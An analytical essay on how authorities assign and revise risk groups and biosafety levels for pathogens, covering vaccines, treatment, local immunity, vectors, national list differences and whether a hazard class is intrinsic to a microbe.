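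The vaccine strain has a lower class because it is a weaker virus, not because of the vaccine supply. American rules on select agents, the pathogens the government controls most tightly because of the threat they could pose, show this. The government exempted Candid #1 from those rules in February 2003. But according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024), the CDC later confirmed that two mutations make the strain more dangerous again. Since December 2024, a sample with either mutation has counted as a select agent.

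NIH's list places several vaccine strains in a lower risk group than the wild virus. The yellow fever vaccine strain, for example, is in group 2, while the wild virus is in group 3 even though the vaccine protects people against it. Developing a live vaccine therefore tends to add a lower-group entry to the list and leave the original virus's group unchanged.

### Lower containment for vaccinated staff

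American guidance lowered the biosafety level for wild Junín virus but did not change its risk group. The Subcommittee on Arbovirus Laboratory Safety had recorded 21 laboratory infections with the virus, one of them fatal. It lowered the recommended containment from biosafety level 4 to level 3, provided that every worker at risk was immunized and the laboratory passed its exhaust air through fine filters.

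The two conditions seem to protect different people. Immunization protects the staff, while the filters reduce the chance that the virus reaches people outside, who in most countries have no immunity to it. The subcommittee did not need to decide whether the vaccine was available in general, because it could require each laboratory to make it available to the people who needed it.

The subcommittee made a similar exception for the Central European tick-borne encephalitis viruses, which infect the brain. Laboratories could work with them at level 3 if all staff at risk were immunized. The vaccine was still investigational and had no US license, but laboratories could get it through a US Army research institute. An unlicensed vaccine was therefore enough to lower the containment level. But the subcommittee provisionally kept the closely related Russian spring-summer encephalitis virus at level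 4.

The FDA later approved a tick-borne encephalitis vaccine. CDC's *ACIP Evidence to Recommendations Framework for Tick-Borne Encephalitis (TBE) Vaccination*, which concerns laboratory workers, explains that nobody has run an efficacy trial because the disease is too rare. The best evidence comes from Austria, where researchers estimated that vaccination was 99% effective in a period when the FDA-approved product made up at least 90% of the vaccine in use. That product is based on the European subtype, one of the virus's three main subtypes.

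NIH nevertheless kept all the tick-borne encephalitis viruses in group 4 in its 2024 amendment. It must have considered at least part of this virus family, because the same amendment revised the group 2 entries for two relatives, West Nile virus and Saint Louis encephalitis virus. As with Ebola, the group 4 entry includes viruses for which the evidence of protection is weaker, but it also includes the Central European viruses, for which a licensed vaccine works very well.

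### The case for moving scrub typhus to group 2

The same question arises for scrub typhus, but one group lower and with a drug instead of a vaccine. In 2019, Blacksell and colleagues recommended that all countries move *Orientia*, the bacteria that cause the disease, from group 3 to group 2.

Blacksell and colleagues based their first argument on treatment. *Orientia* is sensitive to two common antibiotics, doxycycline and azithromycin, and they cited a clinical trial that compared the two in patients with mild scrub typhus. Neither drug is new or hard to store, so this treatment is about as available as a treatment gets. But it still has to start early. The American biosafety manual they quoted tells laboratories to have a system for reporting fevers among staff, because antibiotics have proven valuable in the early stages of such infections. They also suggested giving staff a card to show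 to doctors who might not recognize the disease.

Their next premise was that scrub typhus does not pass from person to person. Mites carry it, so an infected worker is unlikely to start an outbreak. They treated this as the key difference between groups 2 and 3.

They also relied on the record of laboratory accidents. For *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* (2018), Blacksell, Robinson and colleagues searched the literature and found 25 people who caught scrub typhus through laboratory work between 1931 and 2000. Eight died, all before antibiotics came into use around 1950. One was Dora Lush, an Australian microbiologist who pricked her finger while injecting a mouse in April 1943 and died four weeks later. Her exposure was known at once, but no drug existed to treat her. Blacksell and colleagues found no infections among people who were near a laboratory but did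 not work in it.

This record is weaker evidence that antibiotics work than it may seem. Of the 25 infections, 23 happened before 1950, so the claim that nobody has died since then rests on two infections. Better equipment probably explains much of the fall in infections, and most cases are thought to go unreported, according to the paper. The evidence from patients is a better reason to believe that antibiotics work. The record is more useful as evidence that accidents with *Orientia* tend to harm only the person at the bench.

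Finally, Blacksell and colleagues suggested that *Orientia* may have ended up in group 3 because of its association with two more dangerous relatives, the agents of Rocky Mountain spotted fever and epidemic typhus. If so, the classification was never based on a close look at the bacterium itself. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it as a guess.

The argument is weakest on severity. An agent can move from group 3 to group 2 only if the disease it causes is less than serious, and Blacksell and colleagues accepted that *Orientia* can cause serious infections. Their conclusion follows only if severity is judged in someone who gets antibiotics promptly. That assumption is fair for a worker in a laboratory with a good reporting system but less so for a farmer several days from a clinic, although the farmer is far more likely to catch the disease from a mite than from a laboratory.

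The authors also had a practical motive. People often confuse risk groups with biosafety levels, which pushes work on *Orientia* into level 3 laboratories. These are expensive to build and run, and the authors believed that this had held back research on scrub typhus and a vaccine against it. Their proposal would have kept level 3 for the riskiest work, such as growing more than half a liter of culture at high concentration. Smaller cultures could move to a safety cabinet in a level 2 laboratory.

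No authority appears to have followed the recommendation. NIH still listed *Orientia* in group 3 in April 2024, more than four years later.

### SARS-CoV-2 in the European Union

The European Commission added SARS-CoV-2 to group 3 of its list in *Commission Directive (EU) 2020/739*, adopted on June 3, 2020. The EU defines that group as agents for which effective prevention or treatment usually exists. Yet the Commission wrote in the recitals, which give its reasons, that there was "no vaccine or effective treatment currently available". On that point, the virus matched the definition of group 4.

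The Commission then mentioned the international research effort and the large number of vaccines in development. It cited scientific evidence and the advice of experts from all member states, and concluded that the virus "should therefore" be in group 3. It's hard to see how candidate vaccines could satisfy a clause about what is usually available. They meet only part of the first condition in the table above, and in June 2020 nobody knew whether any of them would work.

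Other parts of the recitals better support placing the virus in group 3. The Commission noted that it closely resembles the SARS and MERS viruses, which were already on the list. It also wrote that SARS-CoV-2 "can cause severe human disease". The EU uses that wording for group 3, and drops the "can" for group 4. The group 3 wording was more accurate, since most infected people did not become severely ill. On this reading, the Commission gave more weight to severity than to treatment where the two pointed to different groups.

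Laboratory capacity may have mattered too. The Commission wanted diagnostic laboratories to keep working, so it required containment level 3 only for work that grows the virus and allowed other tests at level 2. Putting the virus in group 4 would presumably have confined much of the research to the few maximum-containment laboratories during a pandemic.

According to Eurofound's *Update to the biological agents directive to include SARS-CoV-2* (2020), the European Trade Union Confederation wanted the virus in group 4 instead because of the risk to workers' health. Some members of the European Parliament also objected. The European Parliament's *Employment MEPs reach consensus with Commission on workers’ health and safety* reports that the Parliament's employment committee rejected a resolution against the classification by 35 votes to 5, with 15 abstentions, after the Commission offered additional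 safeguards for workers.

The Commission promised to review the classification if necessary, in light of "the development of a possible vaccine" and other evidence, but set no date. Under the EU's definitions, a vaccine would first have made SARS-CoV-2 fit group 3, where it had already been placed. Only a further change, such as milder disease, would have justified moving it down to group 2.

### How quickly classes change

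In these cases, a new vaccine or drug did not by itself lower a wild pathogen's class, even after many years. In 2024, NIH still had Junín virus in group 4 about four decades after scientists developed its vaccine, and *Orientia* in group 3 more than seventy years after antibiotics arrived. *Zaire ebolavirus* was still in group 4 nearly nine years after the first results from Guinea. NIH did move SARS-CoV-2 down about four years after the first COVID-19 vaccines, but countermeasures were not the only reason. Other pathogens may have moved faster, but these have unusually good countermeasures, so one would expect them to be among the quickest.

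Authorities can update their lists quickly. The EU added SARS-CoV-2 within months of the first outbreaks and gave member states until November 24, 2020, to comply. Lowering an agent's class is less urgent, because a class that is too high costs money and slows research, while one that is too low could contribute to an outbreak. Officials also have to give each agent a single class for all the laboratories the list covers, so they can't put Junín virus in group 3 where the vaccine is available and in group 4 where it isn't.

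A biosafety level can be made conditional on vaccination, which is probably why American experts were willing to lower containment for Junín virus without changing its risk group. They could name the vaccine, require it for every worker at risk and keep the old level everywhere else.

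## How immunity, vectors and local spread change the class

Along with the medicine available locally, a microbe's risk group in WHO's 2004 manual depends on how the microbe spreads and which hosts it can infect. Both may depend on four local conditions: existing immunity, the density and movement of hosts, the presence of suitable vectors, and standards of hygiene. Vectors are animals, usually insects or ticks, that carry a microbe from one host to another.

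Immunity reduces the number of people who can catch a disease, and crowding increases the number of people each patient meets. Yellow fever virus cannot normally pass from one person to another without the right mosquito, and cholera does not spread easily in a city that keeps sewage out of its drinking water. These conditions are external to the microbe, but they can determine whether it spreads readily, which is part of WHO's definition of group 4.

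WHO kept the idea in its 2020 manual, even though it no longer used risk groups to choose precautions. The manual tells laboratories to find out whether an agent is endemic in the local population, because research on an agent that is not prevalent locally "will pose a greater risk" than the same work where it is endemic. WHO lists a lack of endemicity as a factor that worsens the consequences of an accident, not one that makes an accident more likely, which makes sense because a needle is equally likely to slip in either place.

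### Why endemicity might lower the risk

WHO's explanation is that people are more likely to be susceptible to an agent that doesn't circulate among them, so an infection that starts in a laboratory is more likely to spread. Another possible reason, which WHO doesn't give, is that an escape adds little to the total number of infections where the disease is already common.

The two reasons often apply together, because many diseases leave people immune after they recover, but either can apply without the other. HIV is present in practically every country, and almost nobody is immune to it. A laboratory infection would add very little to the existing epidemic, but the people around the infected worker would be no better protected than if the virus were new. In a country that has eliminated polio through vaccination, most people are immune, so an escaped virus would probably not spread far,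 but even a few cases would be the first in years.

Immunity is a better reason than existing local spread for treating an agent as less dangerous, because immunity reduces the number of people who fall ill. Local spread doesn't make an extra patient any less ill. It may somewhat reduce the harm from an escape, because some of the people infected would have caught the disease later anyway and local doctors already know how to recognize it. Otherwise, it mostly makes the harm harder to notice.

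### An escaped virus at different levels of immunity

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is with the basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Suppose a virus has an R0 of 3, and a laboratory worker who has caught it goes home to a city where 20% of people are immune. A fifth of the infections that would otherwise have happened now do not, so the average number of people each case infects is

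R = 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4.

The virus can spread in this city, but it may still die out by chance if the first few patients happen to infect nobody. How likely that is depends on how much patients differ from one another. A common assumption is a geometric distribution, in which a patient is most likely to infect nobody and larger numbers become steadily rarer. Let q be the probability that a chain of infections starting with one person eventually dies out. The chain dies out only if the chains started by everyone that person infects also die out. For a geometric distribution, this gives

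q = 1 / (1 + R(1 − q)).

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the smaller one is correct when R is above 1. The chance that one escaped case starts a major outbreak is therefore 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58%.

If 70% of people are immune, R falls to 0.9. Each generation of cases is then smaller on average than the one before, so every chain eventually dies out. The average cluster, including the laboratory worker, contains 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases. Most clusters are smaller, but a few large ones raise the average. The worker infects nobody a little more than half the time.

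The dividing line is at two-thirds immunity, where each case infects one other person on average. Immunity is close to that level where a disease is endemic and steady, because each case there causes about one new case. WHO's comparison of places where an agent is endemic with places where it is absent is therefore similar to comparing 70% immunity with 20%, at least for diseases that leave people immune.

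Treatment has a separate effect. Suppose the virus kills 2% of the people it infects, and a new drug halves that to 1%. In a city of one million where nobody tries to stop the virus, the expected toll of a single escape would be:

| Share immune | R | Chance of a major outbreak | Expected infections | Expected deaths without the drug | Expected deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 67% | 627,000 | 12,500 | 6,300 |
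| 20% | 2.4 | 58% | 410,000 | 8,200 | 4,100 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 33% | 97,000 | 1,900 | 970 |
| 70% | 0.9 | None | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the first three rows, the expected number of infections is the chance of a major outbreak multiplied by its size. In the standard epidemic model, an outbreak with an R of 2.4 eventually infects about 88% of susceptible people, or roughly 700,000 in this city.

The drug halves the expected deaths at every level of immunity. Raising immunity from 20% to 70% reduces them by a factor of about 40,000, because it prevents the major outbreak. A drug could do more if it also made patients less contagious. Cutting transmission by a quarter would lower R from 2.4 to 1.8 and the chance of a major outbreak from 58% to 44%.

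The virus spreads readily in the city with 20% immunity but dies out in the city with 70%. Under WHO's definitions, officials in two countries with such different levels of immunity could reasonably put the virus in different groups, even if they had the same drugs.

The calculation treats immunity as complete, although many vaccines protect against severe illness better than against infection. It also assumes that people mix at random, but in a real city with 70% immunity overall, the virus could still spread through a neighborhood where few people are immune. Finally, it leaves out the official response, which would normally include isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

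The 58% figure also depends heavily on the geometric distribution, under which 29% of patients infect nobody. If patients varied less and only 9% infected nobody (a Poisson distribution), the chance of a major outbreak would be 88%. If a few patients caused most of the infections and 72% infected nobody (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion of 0.1), the chance would be 13%. At 70% immunity, the average cluster is 10 cases under all three distributions.

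Immunity can also fall. Fewer people are now immune to smallpox than when routine vaccination ended, so an escape from one of the remaining stocks would be more dangerous today even if the stored virus hasn't changed.

### When the vector is missing

WHO's statement about endemic agents has an exception that is clearer in the rules for animal diseases. In May 2008, the World Organisation for Animal Health, then known as OIE, adopted a laboratory standard that it has since revised. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Veterinary Microbiology Laboratory and Animal Facilities* (2012) explained that some pathogens need a specific vector or an intermediate host before they can infect animals. It said that these pathogens pose a lower risk to animal health where those species do not occur or where the climate makes it hard for them to survive.

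WHO treats a pathogen's absence from the local community as a reason for more concern, whereas OIE treats some absent pathogens as less dangerous. These views are compatible because diseases can be absent for different reasons. Yellow fever is endemic in parts of the Amazon, where many people are immune through vaccination or past infection. In the cities of southern Asia, the virus has never become established and few people are immune, but the mosquitoes that carry it are plentiful. Few people in northern Norway are immune either, but the mosquitoes could not survive the winter there.

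WHO's statement should apply only to diseases that could spread locally if they arrived. Read literally, it implies that work on yellow fever virus is riskier in both southern Asia and Norway than in the Amazon. That is plausible for southern Asia, but in Norway the virus has no way to spread between people, so R0 is close to zero and it hardly matters how many people are immune.

The OIE's risk group definitions also refer to local spread. Group 1 includes organisms that cause disease in animals but are "enzootic", the animal equivalent of endemic, and not subject to official control. A microbe that makes cattle ill can therefore be in the lowest group if it is already common and the government isn't trying to control it. Groups 2 and 3 can include exotic and enzootic diseases, but only those under official control.

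Under these definitions, a government could change a pathogen's group by starting a control program. The pathogen would no longer fit that part of group 1, even though neither it nor the herds had changed. This makes sense if the concern is how much an escape adds to existing infections. One more infected farm matters little while the disease is widespread, but it could undo years of work once farmers have cleared the disease from their herds.

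OIE was less consistent about vectors. It said that group 2 animal pathogens do not depend on vectors or intermediate hosts, while pathogens in groups 3 and 4 may. Read strictly, this would put a mosquito-borne disease in a higher group even in a country too cold for the mosquito. But OIE presented the features of groups 2 and 3 as examples, so a national authority could presumably make an exception.

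### West Nile and Saint Louis encephalitis viruses

West Nile virus, which mosquitoes carry, reached the United States in 1999 and became endemic. In 2024, NIH moved it from group 3 to group 2, along with the related Saint Louis encephalitis virus. The reason NIH gave for the change was not that West Nile had become endemic.

NIH said in its Federal Register notice that it wanted to be consistent with the containment guidance in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual it publishes with the CDC. It had given the same reason when it proposed the change in the Federal Register (2023). NIH did not mention endemicity either time. All the public comments on the change supported it, and it took effect on September 30, 2024.

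The manual's sixth edition had already lowered the recommended containment for both viruses to biosafety level 2. According to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* from ABSA, a professional association for biosafety specialists, laboratories still need a risk assessment if they work with extremely concentrated virus or create aerosols. The manual's recommendations for individual pathogens, called *Agent Summary Statements*, are meant only as a starting point for a laboratory's own assessment.

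NIH therefore reversed its usual order of reasoning, starting with the recommended containment level and changing the risk group to match. It described the change as harmonizing the viruses' "Risk Group (RG) categorization" with the manual, and so treated the manual's containment recommendation as a risk group. WHO had tried to end this confusion between groups and levels in 2020.

Some virologists attribute the lower biosafety level for West Nile virus to its endemicity in the United States and its generally minor symptoms. Endemicity may well have played a part, but only because a mosquito that escaped from a laboratory would join many infected mosquitoes already outside. Immunity in the local population could not be the reason, because the virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes and people almost never pass it on. An infected laboratory worker is therefore very unlikely to start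 an outbreak, even if nobody nearby is immune.

The usually minor symptoms are a better reason for group 2, and would apply in any country. They also matter to laboratory staff, whose risk doesn't depend on whether the virus is circulating outside. Emory University's *West Nile Virus (WNV)* lists 20 reported cases, none fatal, of workers who caught the virus through the skin, for example from a needle, while handling infected fluids and tissues. Emory still uses an enhanced version of level 2 for laboratory work with the virus.

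### SARS-CoV-2 and its relatives

The case that local immunity affects a virus's risk group is stronger with SARS-CoV-2. NIH lowered the virus's risk group to align with the CDC's new containment advice, so here too the risk group followed the containment level. But the government review behind the change also covered population immunity. NIH did not say how much immunity counted compared with the other factors.

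The CDC gave no reason in its guidance. According to Virginia Tech, the agency had reviewed "current pathogen characteristics and population impact". NIH's 2026 draft policy lists the factors that determine a risk group under nearly the same two headings, so the draft may formalize a method the government was already using.

By 2024, most Americans had caught the virus, received a vaccine or both. Their immunity mainly made serious illness less likely, much like the drug that halves the fatality rate. Unlike in the calculation above, people could still catch the virus again, and it continued to circulate. For a move from group 3 to group 2, however, making serious illness less likely matters more than preventing infection.

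The new class was also partly a return to the default. NIH's list puts all coronaviruses in group 2 except the SARS and MERS viruses. The 2020 rating of SARS-CoV-2 was a temporary exception, and when NIH withdrew it, the virus returned to group 2.

The default is hard to reconcile with the argument from immunity. A coronavirus newly discovered in bats would start in group 2 unless NIH made another exception, even though nobody would have immunity to it. The CDC is more careful. In March 2025, it specified that its containment guidance covers only SARS-CoV-2 and that laboratories should not extend it to other coronaviruses, even those of the same species. It tells laboratories that work with new coronaviruses to assess the risk in detail, considering their location, their activities and the particular virus.

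Local spread can also affect how laboratories ship SARS-CoV-2. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* generally allows them to ship virus cultures as Category B, the less strict of two transport categories for infectious substances. But for certain variants, the sender may have to consider Category A, taking into account whether the variant is circulating at the package's origin and destination. Two identical vials could therefore need different packaging if they are going to different countries.

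### How much national lists differ

If countries followed WHO's advice, their lists should differ where their immunity, vectors and diseases differ. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) compares the NIH, EU and Chinese lists. China numbers its classes in reverse, with 1 as the most dangerous, so the Chinese classes below are renumbered to match the others.

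Their tables include 42 agents with a class on all three lists. Leaving aside weakened laboratory and vaccine strains, the lists agree on 23 of these agents, differ only for certain strains of 7, and disagree outright on the other 12:

| Agents | NIH | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern and western equine encephalitis viruses | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis, yellow fever, monkeypox and Saint Louis encephalitis viruses | 3 | 3 | 4 |
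| Omsk hemorrhagic fever and Kyasanur Forest disease viruses | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthrax bacterium and rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dengue virus and *E. coli* O157:H7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

These figures describe the lists from around 2011. The tables focus on possible biological weapons, so the rate of disagreement may differ for more ordinary microbes.

China put six of the twelve agents in a higher class than both NIH and the EU did, and local conditions explain this well. All six are viruses from Africa or the Americas, and China's highest class explicitly includes agents not found in the country. Monkeypox virus has since spread in China, so that rule alone would no longer keep it in the highest class.

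But China did not apply the rule consistently. It put Rift Valley fever virus one class lower, even though the disease was then known only in Africa and the Arabian Peninsula.

Local conditions explain less of the difference between NIH and the EU. They could explain why NIH gave eastern and western equine encephalitis viruses a lower class, since both circulate in North America but not in Europe. Dengue also fits, because it is endemic in Puerto Rico and was not endemic in mainland Europe. Omsk hemorrhagic fever and Kyasanur Forest disease do not fit. They occur in Siberia and India, so both are foreign to the United States and the EU, but NIH put them one group higher than the EU did. Anthrax and *E. coli* O157:H7 occur on both sides of the Atlantic, yet the EU gave them a higher class than NIH did. Rabies was common in American wildlife and rare in much of western Europe, which fits its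 lower class at NIH. But it killed many people in China, where its class was as high as in the EU.

Even the explanation for eastern equine encephalitis virus is doubtful. American authorities put the virus in risk group 2, but the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on Containment for Work with Eastern Equine Encephalitis virus* recommends biosafety level 3 for diagnostic work that might isolate it, and allows level 2 only under certain conditions if a level 3 laboratory is not available. A virus's risk group and biosafety level may differ, but NIH treated such a mismatch for West Nile virus as a reason to change its group.

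All three authorities put the agents of Japanese encephalitis and tuberculosis in group 3, although local conditions differ. Japanese encephalitis is endemic in China but not in the EU or the mainland United States, and tuberculosis is much more common in China than in either. Local conditions could have offset one another in some of these cases (China vaccinates children against Japanese encephalitis, for example), but it seems more likely that the authorities mainly considered the microbe and the disease it causes.

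ABSA's database of national classifications shows the same pattern for West Nile virus. It lists the virus in group 3 for Canada, where it is endemic, as it is in the United States, and for Singapore and the United Kingdom, where it is not. The database still shows NIH's old classification, so other entries may also be out of date. For example, it lists the virus in group 2 for the EU, but Tian and Zheng found it in group 3.

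Some oddities in the official lists also come from history and mistakes. NIH listed Saint Louis encephalitis virus in the wrong group, the alphaviruses, until someone commenting on the 2023 proposal pointed this out. Tian and Zheng found that NIH and the EU still listed Hendra virus, which can pass from horses to people, under its older name, equine morbillivirus. They also noted that some countries rely mainly on American or European lists, which would make classifications agree even where local conditions differ.

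Tian and Zheng recommended reducing the inconsistencies between lists. That makes sense for inconsistencies caused by mistakes and outdated names, but a country is doing what WHO asked when it ranks yellow fever virus higher because its people have no immunity and its cities have mosquitoes that can spread the virus.

The EU has included local spread more explicitly in a different ranking, which it uses to judge how serious a threat each agent would be as a weapon. Tian and Zheng give the formula as

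T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C.

T is the threat level, and B is a base score that accounts for how common the disease currently is in Europe. M is mortality, A is the agent's ability to spread as an aerosol, and D is its ability to spread between people, which includes the number of susceptible people. Tr covers available drugs and vaccines, and C is how easily someone could produce the agent. Susceptibility multiplies the score while treatment is only subtracted from it, so a good drug makes relatively little difference to the ranking of an agent that scores highly on everything else.

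## Is a hazard class a property of the agent or of its circumstances?

UCLA told its researchers that a risk group reflects the "intrinsic risk of the agent", but NIH moved SARS-CoV-2 to a lower risk group after a review that covered vaccines and population immunity. Whether UCLA's description is consistent with NIH's decision depends on what "intrinsic" means, which philosophers have defined fairly exactly.

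### Intrinsic and relational properties

A thing has an intrinsic property because of the way it is in itself, whatever its surroundings. It has a relational property only in relation to something else, so it can lose the property without itself changing. Philosophers usually call relational properties "extrinsic". Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, uses himself as an example. If his brother ceased to exist, he would still be male, but he would no longer be a brother.

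The usual way to tell whether a property is intrinsic or relational is to imagine a perfect duplicate, which must share all the original's intrinsic properties but can differ in its relational ones. Two vials of virus that match atom for atom must contain the same genome, but one might be the only sample in its country while the other is one of thousands.

A microbe's ability to cause disease is a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and a virus in a freezer can be pathogenic even if it never infects anyone. Some philosophers hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, as when a glass's fragility comes from its atomic structure.

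Jennifer McKitrick disagreed in "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003). One of her examples, borrowed from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that can open a certain door. If somebody changes the lock, the key loses this power, although the key itself hasn't changed. She also argues that a city vulnerable to bombers stops being vulnerable once a perfect air defense system is set up outside it, even though nothing in the city has changed. The key is the closer parallel to a microbe, because vaccinating people is a little like changing the lock.

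Park replies that a thing can have a disposition that it can't currently show. The key would open the door if somebody put the old lock back, so it still has the power, which comes from its shape and solidity. Likewise, the city would suffer if the defense system failed. He adds that relational dispositions explain nothing, since the key's shape already explains why the door opens.

This reply is less convincing for the city than for the key. Park writes that the city "would be vulnerable" if the defense system were destroyed, which suggests that it isn't vulnerable while the system stands. His standard is also very broad. If a key can open a door whenever some change of lock would let it, then almost every key can open almost every door, and the standard doesn't help anyone choose a key for a particular door.

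The two sides seem to describe different properties. "Opens locks of this shape" is intrinsic to the key, while "opens the front door of this house" also depends on the lock. The same key can have both properties, so the question is which one a particular word refers to. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* makes a related point about a colored disc and a person who would see it as yellow. One could say that the disc is disposed to affect the person, that the person is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair has the disposition. Lewis says the choice doesn't matter in simple cases. It does matter for a disease, because a vaccine changes the person but not the microbe.

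### The argument that risk groups are relational

The case for calling a risk group relational has three premises:

1. The criteria in the definitions determine an agent's risk group.
2. Some of those criteria concern things outside the agent, such as whether people have a vaccine.
3. Two identical samples in different surroundings can meet different criteria.

If all three are true, identical samples can belong to different groups, so the group is a relational property.

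In practice, the criteria don't always determine the group. Official lists have kept *Zaire ebolavirus* and Junín virus in group 4 despite good vaccines. But even if an agent's group is simply whatever the official list gives, it still depends on an official decision, which can change without any change in the microbe.

The existence of a vaccine is poor evidence that a microbe is mild. Smallpox was the first disease for which doctors had a vaccine, and it killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. Perhaps the lists are nonetheless meant to track intrinsic danger, and officials use the existence of a treatment as rough evidence that the danger is low. This would explain why new vaccines so rarely change a microbe's group.

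A better objection to the premise about outside criteria is that whether a drug works against a microbe depends on the microbe. Susceptibility to doxycycline, for example, is an intrinsic property of *Orientia*, the bacteria that cause scrub typhus, and the treatment clause could refer to that kind of property.

It could, but the definitions depend on whether treatment is available, and a microbe can be susceptible to a drug that nobody has. The bacteria that killed Dora Lush in 1943 were presumably as susceptible to doxycycline as today's are, but nobody had made the drug yet. If susceptibility alone were enough, the clause would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every microbe is probably susceptible to some molecule that chemists haven't found. Officials could never show that no such molecule existed for a disease.

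The objection does identify a difference that is missing from the definitions. Patients go untreated whether a bacterium evolves resistance to a drug or the only factory that makes the drug closes. But the bacterium changes only in the first case, so only the factory closure shows that a risk group depends on the bacterium's circumstances as well as the bacterium itself.

Because NIH uses a single list, identical vials in Boston and Houston are always in the same risk group. That group can change over time, though, as it did for samples of SARS-CoV-2 frozen in 2020. Under WHO's scheme, the group can also differ between countries. WHO accepts this in its 2020 manual, writing that a classification "should not be considered static" and can vary with geography and time.

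Authorities classify kinds of microbes, not individual samples, so when NIH lowered the risk group of SARS-CoV-2, the change also applied to frozen samples from 2020. NIH could say that it made the change because the typical virus of 2024 was milder than that of 2020. On this account, the frozen samples' risk group depended on how the virus evolved after they were frozen, which is another fact about their circumstances.

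The argument therefore works for the definitions as WHO and NIH have written them, but it doesn't show that the microbe matters little. Weight, another of McKitrick's examples, depends on both a person's mass and the local gravity, so the same person weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon. Yet most differences in weight between people on Earth come from the people, and most of the difference between Ebola virus and a cold virus likewise comes from the viruses. A risk group is still closer to weight than to mass, because it measures effective hazard, the harm that a pathogen could do given the tools, defenses and population around it.

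### Fixing the reference conditions

Scientists often remove this kind of variation by specifying the conditions. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the coast, but "boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure" is true of water everywhere, so it describes the water alone.

NIH defines its risk groups by an agent's effect on healthy adults, which fixes the condition of the infected person. If NIH fixed every other relevant condition too, its risk groups would be intrinsic in the same sense as a boiling point at a stated pressure.

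But NIH has fixed only some of them. It doesn't specify which vaccines and drugs the healthy adult can get, or as of what date. "Healthy" also doesn't specify immunity, so the reference person can change while the definition stays the same. Healthy American adults had no immunity to SARS-CoV-2 at the start of 2020, but by 2024 most had some.

An authority could close this gap by asking what a microbe would do to a healthy adult with no immunity, treated with the medicines on sale on a stated date. A later vaccine then couldn't change the group. But the group would become less useful each year, because a laboratory manager wants to know what would happen to people exposed now. The authority could update the date every few years, as statisticians do with the base year of a price index. If it also reclassified each microbe under the old conditions, everyone could see whether a group changed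 because of the microbe or because of the medicine.

A microbe's risk group can depend on circumstances even if it rarely changes. The same star has been nearest to the Sun throughout recorded history, yet being nearest depends on where the other stars are. It is important to get this question right, even though some people may find it academic, because someone who believes that a group is intrinsic has no reason to check whether the list still reflects current medicine and immunity. Outdated entries are easy to miss when authorities revise their lists so rarely that many scientists will retire before the group of the microbe they study changes.

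### How chemical rules avoid the problem

Chemical regulators do classify by intrinsic properties. The main international scheme is the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which the European Union applies through its CLP regulation (for classification, labelling and packaging). For poisons that people might swallow, both use the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. A chemical with an LD50 of at most 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight is in category 1, the most dangerous, and one with an LD50 between 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram is in category 4.

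Doctors can treat cyanide poisoning, but cyanide's hazard category does not depend on how effective or available the antidotes are. Park also uses cyanide as an example of an intrinsic disposition, because its power to kill comes from its own structure.

Chemical classes have reference conditions too. Laboratories usually measure oral toxicity in rats, and the GHS defines a flammable gas by its behavior in air at 20°C and normal atmospheric pressure. But these conditions don't change when medicine improves. Suppliers sometimes put the same chemical in different categories because they rely on different test data, but then they disagree about the chemical itself rather than its surroundings.

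The European Union ignores antidotes when it classifies a poison but considers treatment when it classifies a virus. It could make the two consistent by grouping microbes by what they do to an untreated adult with no immunity and listing countermeasures separately. Rabies virus, which NIH puts in group 2, would then rank among the microbes that cause the most severe disease. Laboratories would have to check the list of countermeasures to learn that a very good vaccine exists.

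There is some reason to treat microbes differently, though. A poison can't multiply, so the amount spilled limits the harm it can do. An escaped virus might infect one person or half a city, depending largely on how many people are immune. A hazard class that ignores circumstances therefore leaves out more about a virus than about a poison.

### Counting a treatment twice

A hazard class that depends on circumstances such as treatment can mislead a laboratory that uses it as the first step of a risk assessment, because the laboratory may count treatment twice. WHO in 2004 and NIH in 1996 both listed treatment again as a factor in the next step.

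Suppose a virus kills 20% of the people it infects, and a drug cuts this to 2%. Officials put the virus in group 3 instead of group 4 because of the drug. A laboratory's safety committee then starts from group 3 and relaxes its precautions further because the drug exists. The committee has counted the drug's tenfold reduction twice, as if the virus killed 0.2% of the people it infected instead of 2%.

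Reconsidering treatment is useful when the committee has new information, for example that staff can't get a drug in time or that a vaccine is available only to them, because the committee can then correct the assumption about treatment behind the risk group. But the lists don't state that assumption, so the committee often can't tell whether it is correcting it or repeating a step already taken in assigning the group.

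NIH's rules limit the harm from double counting, because a committee needs NIH's approval to lower containment, and experiments that put new DNA into group 4 agents "shall" take place at biosafety level 4. But a committee can also raise the level for a risky procedure, and one that double counts could decide not to.

### WHO's case-by-case assessment

WHO's 2020 manual no longer starts with the risk group. Laboratories instead start by gathering information about the microbe, the planned work, the staff and the surroundings. They then rate the likelihood of an exposure or release as unlikely, possible or likely, and its consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. The two ratings together give an initial risk, and the laboratory adds precautions until it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

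WHO illustrates the method with an unnamed microbe that spreads through the air, can infect people at a low dose and responds to available treatments:

| Work | Initial risk | Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Examining sputum under a microscope | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Growing the microbe on solid media to test antibiotics | Medium | Heightened, such as respirators | Low |
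| Growing less than 50 milliliters, including resistant strains | High | Heightened, such as a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
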